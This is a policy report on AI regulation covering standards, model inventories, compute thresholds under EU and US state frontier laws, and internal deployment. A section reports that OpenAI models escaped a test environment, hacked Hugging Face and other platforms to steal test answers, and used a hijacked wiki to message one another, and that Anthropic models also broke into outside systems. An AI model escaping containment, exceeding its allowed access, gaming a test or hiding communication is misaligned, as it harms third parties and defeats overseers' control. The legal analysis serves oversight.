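Organisations often build their compliance frameworks on one of two voluntary standards. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It has four functions. As Bloomberg Government explains them, an organisation assigns responsibility (*govern*), documents its uses and the harms they might cause (*map*), tests for problems such as bias and inaccuracy (*measure*), and decides how to respond (*manage*).

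A bank might make its head of business lending responsible for the loan summaries in the table above. It might note that a summary could leave out facts in an applicant's favour, then compare a sample of summaries with the full files. If too many left out something important, the bank could stop using the tool. NIST doesn't say how many errors are too many, and it doesn't issue certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It can then pay an independent certification body to check whether it meets the requirements.

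A certificate confirms that the organisation's management system meets the standard within a stated scope, not that a particular model is safe. A company could certify its customer-facing business and leave out its research. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, so the standard isn't only for companies that buy AI. But a certified frontier company still largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as it does in its safety framework.

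Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 is binding unless a law or a contract makes it so. Before the legislature narrowed it, Colorado's law went furthest, according to Bloomberg Government, by presuming that an organisation had taken reasonable care if it followed a recognised framework. Texas gives a company a defence if it follows the NIST framework or a similar one and finds its own violation through an internal review. In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a legal presumption that a high-risk system meets the AI Act, which relies on European standards for that purpose.

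California's SB 53 requires less of frontier developers. They must explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but the law doesn't specify which standards to follow.

### Forty uses of one model

Suppose a bank lists forty uses of one frontier company's model. Thirty of them help staff write, search documents or produce code. Six answer customers' questions, and four contribute to decisions about loans or suspected fraud.

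This list shows a supervisor where the bank uses the model and who is responsible for each use. The last four entries probably deserve the most attention, because mistakes there could deny people loans or freeze their accounts. The OCC (2026) framework similarly suggests judging risk by the possible consequences of a failure, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

The supervisor also learns that all forty uses depend on one supplier, so an outage could stop them all on the same day. When the US government blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a bank with a good inventory could have looked up which of its uses relied on those models and which of its teams had foreign staff.

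The list could also hide this dependence. If the bank had bought its forty tools from twelve software companies that all used the same model, the supplier column would contain twelve names. The US federal form has this weakness because it includes a field for the vendor but no separate one for the underlying model. Adding a model field would help if vendors were willing to say which model they use.

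The supervisor would learn little from the forty entries about how the frontier company trained its model. On the federal form, agencies are asked to describe any training data, but a customer can only pass on what the developer discloses. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods, and it describes testing and monitoring the model's results as sound practice. These checks could show the bank whether its loan summaries are accurate, but not whether the developer had carried out the biological-weapons tests it promised in its safety framework.

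The list would also omit unreleased models, because customers can't use them. It wouldn't cover how the developer uses its own models either, for example to write code or to train their successors. The developer might keep an inventory of those uses, but a bank supervisor would have no obvious right to see it.

Inventories bind deployers more tightly than frontier developers, mainly because their entries mostly describe uses, which the deployer controls. If a bank's supervisor thinks its high-risk uses lack proper checks, the bank can add the checks or switch the tools off. It can't retrain the model or change what happens in the developer's laboratory. Laws that make frontier developers register with a state, as New York's does, instead place the duty on the developer itself.

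### What buyers can demand

Inventories may still affect frontier companies through their customers. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, advises companies to make suppliers show how they classify risks and control their systems. Bloomberg Government recommends that buyers also ask where a model's training data came from, how often the model makes things up and how its behaviour changes after an update.

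A bank that knows it uses a model in forty places can better ask such questions than one that thinks it has five uses. It could combine the forty purchases into one negotiation and refuse to renew unless the developer agreed to share test results and give notice before changing the model. Similarly, OMB has told US agencies to require vendors, where appropriate, to disclose their use of AI. Such a disclosure might have alerted the IRS to the AI in ID.me's service.

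However, the bank's bargaining power depends on whether it can switch to another developer. Moving forty uses to another model would mean testing each one again and perhaps retraining hundreds of employees. The developer knows this, and there are few other frontier companies the bank could use. So an inventory might show that the bank is too dependent on the developer to make demands. That would still be useful to know, since the bank could then keep a second developer's model ready for its most important uses.

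By comparing several banks' inventories, a supervisor can find risks that no single bank would see from its own list. If most large banks rely on the same model for fraud detection, for example, one fault could affect them all. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators are stepping up efforts to contain this kind of risk. What a supervisor could then demand of the model's developer depends on its powers over banks' technology suppliers.

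Customers are also likely to bargain mainly over what affects them. A bank wants accurate answers, reliable service and its data kept confidential, but it may not pay extra to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its interests do sometimes overlap with the public's. For example, it has good reason to ask how well a developer protects its most capable models from theft, because criminals could use a stolen model to attack the bank.

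## Which companies and models the rules cover

Whether a frontier law covers a developer depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois also use a company's revenue to decide how many duties it has.

### The tests

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

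The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, abilities and number of users, among other criteria.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The law classes a developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amended New York text from the New York State Senate and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly use the same two thresholds.

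| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Who can change the numbers | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
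| How the authority learns who is covered | The provider notifies it | No registration | A filing every two years | A filing every year |
| Open-weight models | Lighter duties if there is no systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

Affiliates are companies under common control, so Google DeepMind counts as large because of its parent Alphabet's revenue, whatever its own sales. A start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold little would not be large unless a company with high revenue controlled it. If the start-up trained a frontier model, it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report on each new model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 becomes large in 2028.

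The revenue threshold came out of political negotiation. California's bill set it at $100 million until legislators raised it in response to opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). New York's bill originally used a spending threshold instead, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A spending threshold would have covered well-funded start-ups that a revenue threshold misses, but New York dropped it to match California.

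### Estimating one model's compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute from two numbers. One is the model's parameters, the adjustable values inside it. The other is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. This gives a rule of thumb:

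operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's model was trained with almost four times the computation above which the EU presumes systemic risk. None of the three states counts it as a frontier model, because it used only 38% of their threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to pass that threshold.

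The formula works for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many newer models use only some. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

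### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute from the planned size and data before training begins, but can test its capabilities only once the model exists. Test results also depend on which tests the developer picks and how hard it tries to get good results, whereas the company records the number of operations used in training.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives further reasons for using a compute threshold. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments can track which companies have them. For several years, more compute also made models better in a roughly predictable way. A high threshold therefore covered the models most likely to be dangerous and kept the burden on companies that could afford it.

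Supporters of a narrow law value this clarity. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of California's two thresholds for their "clear and narrow scope", but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that a line drawn too broadly burdens fairly harmless models.

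### What the count misses

Caputo argued in January 2025 that the link between training scale and capability was weakening. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and much of the recent progress had come from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He warned that if this continued, laws based on training scale would lose their effect just as new ways of building models increased the risk.

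Developers still do large training runs, but Caputo's point about reasoning partly applies. Some of the improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning during training, which counts under the state laws, but the rest comes from computing power used while the model is running, which doesn't count under any of the four laws. A user can often get a better answer by letting the same model work ten times as long on a problem, which doesn't change its training compute.

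Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers so that it learns much of what the large one can do. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs only about 7 × 10^23 operations. The state laws don't specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. If it doesn't, the developer doesn't have to report on the small model, even if it is nearly as dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled versions of frontier models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amended law has no such clause.

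State laws are unclear about who counts as a frontier developer when one company trains a model and another does post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Suppose one company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes its weights, and another uses 4 × 10^25 to improve it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the states' threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and neither company used that much alone. A court could decide that the second company is a frontier developer or that nobody is. The EU has a clearer rule. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the second company does here.

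Training also takes less compute as methods improve. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Training DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption and about 3% of the states' threshold. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a model that performs close to the best of its time.

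The rules can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest models of 2024 and is far behind today's best, yet the EU's presumption still applies to it. The Act's definition requires a model to match the most advanced ones, so Meta could argue that Llama 3.1 405B no longer qualifies. None of the states has a similar procedure, so a model that passes 10^26 operations remains a frontier model under their laws however outdated it becomes.

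### How many models are above each line

About eighteen models exceeded the EU's threshold in May 2026, and three of them also exceeded the states' threshold, according to CSIS. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* similarly finds that only a few companies may currently meet both the compute and revenue tests.

That could change soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm doesn't name the analysts behind these numbers, and the first projection looks high beside CSIS's count of three. But the number of models will probably grow, because chips are improving and companies keep buying more of them.

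With 200 models above the threshold, the state laws would cover many that are far from the frontier. The revenue test would then matter more, since it would exempt most of the smaller companies from the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test and a lower threshold, so the number of models it has to supervise could grow much faster than the AI Office's staff.

### Moving the line

The EU can address many of these objections without a new law. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold, though the European Parliament or the Council of member states can object. It could lower the threshold to cover efficient models or raise it as large training runs become ordinary. It can also designate a single model based on its capabilities, which could bring a model like R1 under the heavier duties despite its low training compute.

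Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Act's history shows this flexibility in practice. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Some negotiators noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared, and by December 2023 the negotiators had added separate duties for these models. The Commission has since recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, who must not have ties to AI providers, to advise on classifying models and to warn of systemic risks.

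Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for these provisions, and he accepts that their success depends on how the Commission uses them. Changing a draft during negotiations is also easier than changing the status of a model already on sale. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine. Designation works well while a few known companies build all the leading models, but the Commission can't designate a model it doesn't know about.

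The American state laws are harder to adjust. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed this power and left the Department of Technology only to give yearly advice. New York's new office and Illinois's emergency management agency can also only recommend changes to their laws, in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

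The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out what the department must consider. As far as possible, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute test meets the first two aims better than a capability test, but does poorly on the third because only the developer has the exact figure. A capability test would let outsiders check a released model, but the developer would find out much later whether the law covered it.

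Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An imprecise choice may be tolerable at first because these laws mainly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a disclosure law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to write some documents but can still sell the model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since the state may then learn nothing about it.

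### Who identifies the companies

Under all four laws, a developer first has to decide for itself whether it is covered. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California has no registration system to check this decision. A privately owned developer may publish neither its revenue nor its training compute. If it wrongly concludes that it falls below a coverage threshold, the attorney general might find out only after an incident or from an employee.

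New York goes further by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts, and a privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. A company that should have filed but didn't can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

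Illinois has copied this system but requires renewal every year instead of every two years. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois filing duty begins on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

Kwon and Casper say New York's registration helps identify the developers, but not the systems they use internally. The register still relies on self-assessment, because a company that thinks it is too small won't file. The law doesn't list training compute among the items in the statement, so the state can't check that part of the test from the filing. A developer with revenue under $500 million doesn't have to register, even if it has trained one of the largest models.

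The published lists could still help California. Because the three states use the same tests, a company that files in New York or Illinois has in effect accepted that it is a large frontier developer under California's law too. Competitors and journalists can also see which companies are missing from the lists.

### Older models and open models

The EU generally gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The duties applied immediately to newer models. Meta therefore has another eight months to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024.

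The exception could matter even though companies replace their models often, because a provider may be able to stretch it to cover newer products. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider later builds on one large training run as part of the same model. A company could therefore release a much-improved version in 2026 and argue that it belongs to a model from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff. On this reading, the duties applied to GPT-5 at once only if it came from a new training run, which outsiders can't easily tell. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to document how they decided which of their models already have to comply.

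The state laws have no such grace period for older models. However, they require a model report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so an unmodified model already on sale doesn't need one.

The EU also has lighter rules for some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Uuk explains that a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence needs only a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the model's training data. It doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other developers that the Act otherwise requires. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

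Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so it doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. Meta's licence might have ruled it out anyway, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. DeepSeek's R1 has a more permissive licence and used much less training compute, so it could qualify unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The exemption therefore most helps developers of efficient open models, which a compute threshold is also most likely to misclassify. If the Commission later decides that a model is risky, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

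California, New York and Illinois don't exempt open-weight models. Their definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. New York does exempt academic research at the state's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### Staying outside the rules legally

A company may also organise its business so that a rule doesn't apply. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study how companies could do this under the EU AI Act. They call it "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", and limit the term to conduct that follows the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and makes financial sense.

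They divide such conduct into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the company afterwards:

- **Scope.** The company arranges its product or its links to the EU market so that the Act doesn't apply at all. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that didn't meet the legal definition.
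- **Exemptions.** The Act applies, but the company claims an exception, such as those for open-source models or scientific research. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act covers it but aims for a class with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a car for 2001 so that US regulators would treat it as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental requirements.

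These examples come from other industries because there was little evidence in 2025 of companies doing this under the AI Act. They show that businesses respond to legal definitions, but not how often AI developers will. The financial motive may also be weaker for frontier companies. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. A frontier company might care more about avoiding delays or keeping its methods secret.

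Leading developers have little reason to avoid the rules by staying below the threshold of 10^26 operations. They would have to limit the size of their best models, and could lose far more in sales than they saved on compliance. A developer slightly behind the frontier has more reason to stay just under the threshold, especially if its customers don't need the strongest model. The leading companies have more to gain from disputing whether an updated model is new and whether they have placed it on the market at all.

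## Models tested or used inside the company

Most duties under the frontier laws begin only at release, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to any authority.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

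OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out, entered Hugging Face's systems and took the answers instead of solving the test, and as far as is known, nobody had told them to.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The FBI became involved. The models also breached four other platforms, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). OpenAI called the events "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks,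 then monitored them more strictly (OECD, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). Nobody was physically hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

Anthropic soon disclosed incidents of its own. One of its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment.

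### Placing on the market and own use

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market. OpenAI had not done this with the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and to report serious incidents. Whether the Act's duties apply to this incident may therefore depend on which model did the damage. OpenAI said an internal research model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

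However, under the Commission's guidelines, the unreleased model would count as part of GPT-5.6 Sol, or of another model on sale in Europe, if both came from the same large training run. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI had already placed the unreleased model on the market.

The Act can also apply without a release. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A system is what people work with, such as a coding assistant built from a model, an interface and some tools. The rule doesn't mention models, but Kwon and Casper explain that Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

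This route doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident well. The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI didn't intend its models to enter another company's systems. OpenAI would also have had to supply the system for use in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

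### The research exemptions

Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions for research, and companies could use either to argue that internal work is outside the law.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The word "solely" makes this exemption narrow. Kwon and Casper think it would cover a model that a laboratory trains to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not one that a company uses to speed up the development of its next product. GPT-5.6 Sol can't qualify, because OpenAI sells it. The unreleased model could qualify only if OpenAI had built it purely for science, which seems unlikely because the company normally turns its research into products.

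Article 2(8) is more useful to OpenAI because it exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. A test of an unreleased model's hacking ability fits that description closely, but a test of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't because the model was already on the market.

Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to Article 2(8), so the Act can apply to it. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients. OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment, but the models got out and attacked a real company. A lawyer could argue that the test took place in real-world conditions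 from the moment they got out, though this would stretch a definition written for deliberate trials.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but that it could if the model escaped and then affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

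The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the rule is harder to find in the Act's text. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition only determines which general-purpose models get heavier duties. Whether the Act covers a model depends on what the company has done with it, such as supplying it or putting it into use. Scannell says the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

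On the Commission's view, Anthropic's case would depend on whether any of the three organisations did business in the EU. Anthropic could also argue that its models never escaped, because the company itself had connected them to the internet. It would be odd if this argument helped Anthropic, since the outside organisations suffered the same kind of intrusion whether or not the models had escaped.

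The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU is investigating both companies over these incidents. The AI Office has sent them requests for information.

### Serious incidents in EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until August.

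Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcome. The incident must lead to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. It perhaps comes closest to meeting the third, if the models reached personal data that EU law protects, and the fourth, if damage to a company's computer systems counts as serious harm to property.

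The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes the reporting duty more specific. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. Kwon and Casper read the duty as covering a model's whole life, so it could apply even to a model that is never released. But they also note that the Code applies only to models the Act covers. A company that thinks its unreleased model is outside the Act can therefore argue that the Code doesn't apply either.

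Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the incident to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.

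Much of this disagreement may arise because OpenAI tested both a released and an unreleased model. Article 2(8) is a good argument against a duty to report for the unreleased model, but a poor one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even if the damage had been the same. On this view, the EU's right to a report depended partly on OpenAI's choice to include a released model in the test.

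### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. But it filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September, according to its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The independent security researchers who had made the RubyGems incident public said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing serious to report. The agents may have attempted an attack if the researchers are right, but an attempt that does no harm doesn't clearly meet the Act's definition.

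Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face attack seems to be the worst of its known incidents. Euractiv also notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to qualify. OpenAI may therefore have been obeying an unclear rule, so the contrast doesn't prove that it hid something it had to report.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. On 7 September The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Euractiv reported eleven days later that the company had not reported the incident.

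Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, relied on the earlier account, but his legal points are useful whichever account is correct. He finds it hard to fit the wiki incident into the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the site was dormant. He also explains why a company might report an incident when it isn't sure it has to. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for staying silent.

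Hennis also points out that the Code mentions "near misses", a term that doesn't appear in the Act. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies systemic risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of one. But it doesn't have to send the AI Office an incident report about each near miss, so the Office may never hear about an attack that almost succeeded.

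### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. California's requirement was already in force in July. Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face incident with the four categories in the definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it.

| Category | Harm or risk required | The Hugging Face incident |
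|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
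| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No actual harm, but a materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The first three categories require actual harm, so only the fourth could apply. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models got past its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but they may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide anything. Deception usually implies an intent to mislead, which is difficult to establish in a model.

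The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether the models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition.

They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a break-in with limited damage is far less severe than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Arguably, a model that can break out of a closed environment and hack a company has shown the abilities that might lead to such a disaster. But almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do if something went wrong.

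To apply these conditions, a developer may also need a long investigation into whether its model was deceptive or how much the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to start such an investigation, so the law shouldn't require the answers first.

California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, which needs to include little more than the date, a short description of the incident, and whether it involved internal use. California allows fifteen days for the report and New York allows 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

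Other laws might also apply. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. That law applies whether or not a company has released its model.

### Everyday use inside the company

A company can also use an unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code, checking security or helping train the next model. Researchers call this *internal deployment*. It differs from testing because employees rely on the model's output. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90% of the company's internal code.

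Kwon and Casper give several reasons why internal models may carry more risk than public ones. Safeguards are often removed for a company's own staff, including the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Companies may also let the model change experimental code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot can't do. And a model that helps build its successors affects products that will reach the public later.

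An analysis of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and a proposed US federal law found three gaps.

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could expand use from ten engineers to a thousand without knowing when the duty began. The federal bill would cover developers broadly, but would ban only non-compliant release outside the company.

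**One-off assessment.** A public model usually has a version number and a release date, so a company knows when to assess it. An internal model can change every day as engineers train it further or connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January and modifies it throughout February. By March the system may have very different abilities, yet the company could treat each change as too small to disclose. The two state laws require summaries every quarter. The EU's Code instead requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, but the provider judges what is material.

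Customers, journalists and outside researchers can examine a public model, but only the company knows what its internal models can do. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents has to know there is something to ask about. Under the EU's Code, providers send the AI Office detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for a purely internal model, the office mainly sees the company's general safety framework.

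Kwon and Casper published this comparison in January 2026, before New York's governor signed the amendments to the state's law in March. Their New York entries still look accurate because they already describe the registration system and California-style wording that the amendments introduced. The comparison omits Illinois, whose law came in July. Kwon and Casper criticize California and New York for having no independent way to verify what companies report. Illinois will partly address this problem by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028. An auditor could ask to see how a company handles its internal models, which a regulator reading a summary can't do.

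The Illinois law doesn't close the first gap, however. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the law names development as one of its triggers. But the law's main disclosure duties begin at deployment, so it covers internal use indirectly, through risk assessments and audits.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

Unlike California's law, the EU Act doesn't explicitly mention internal use. Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act covers such use, and sets out the arguments on both sides.

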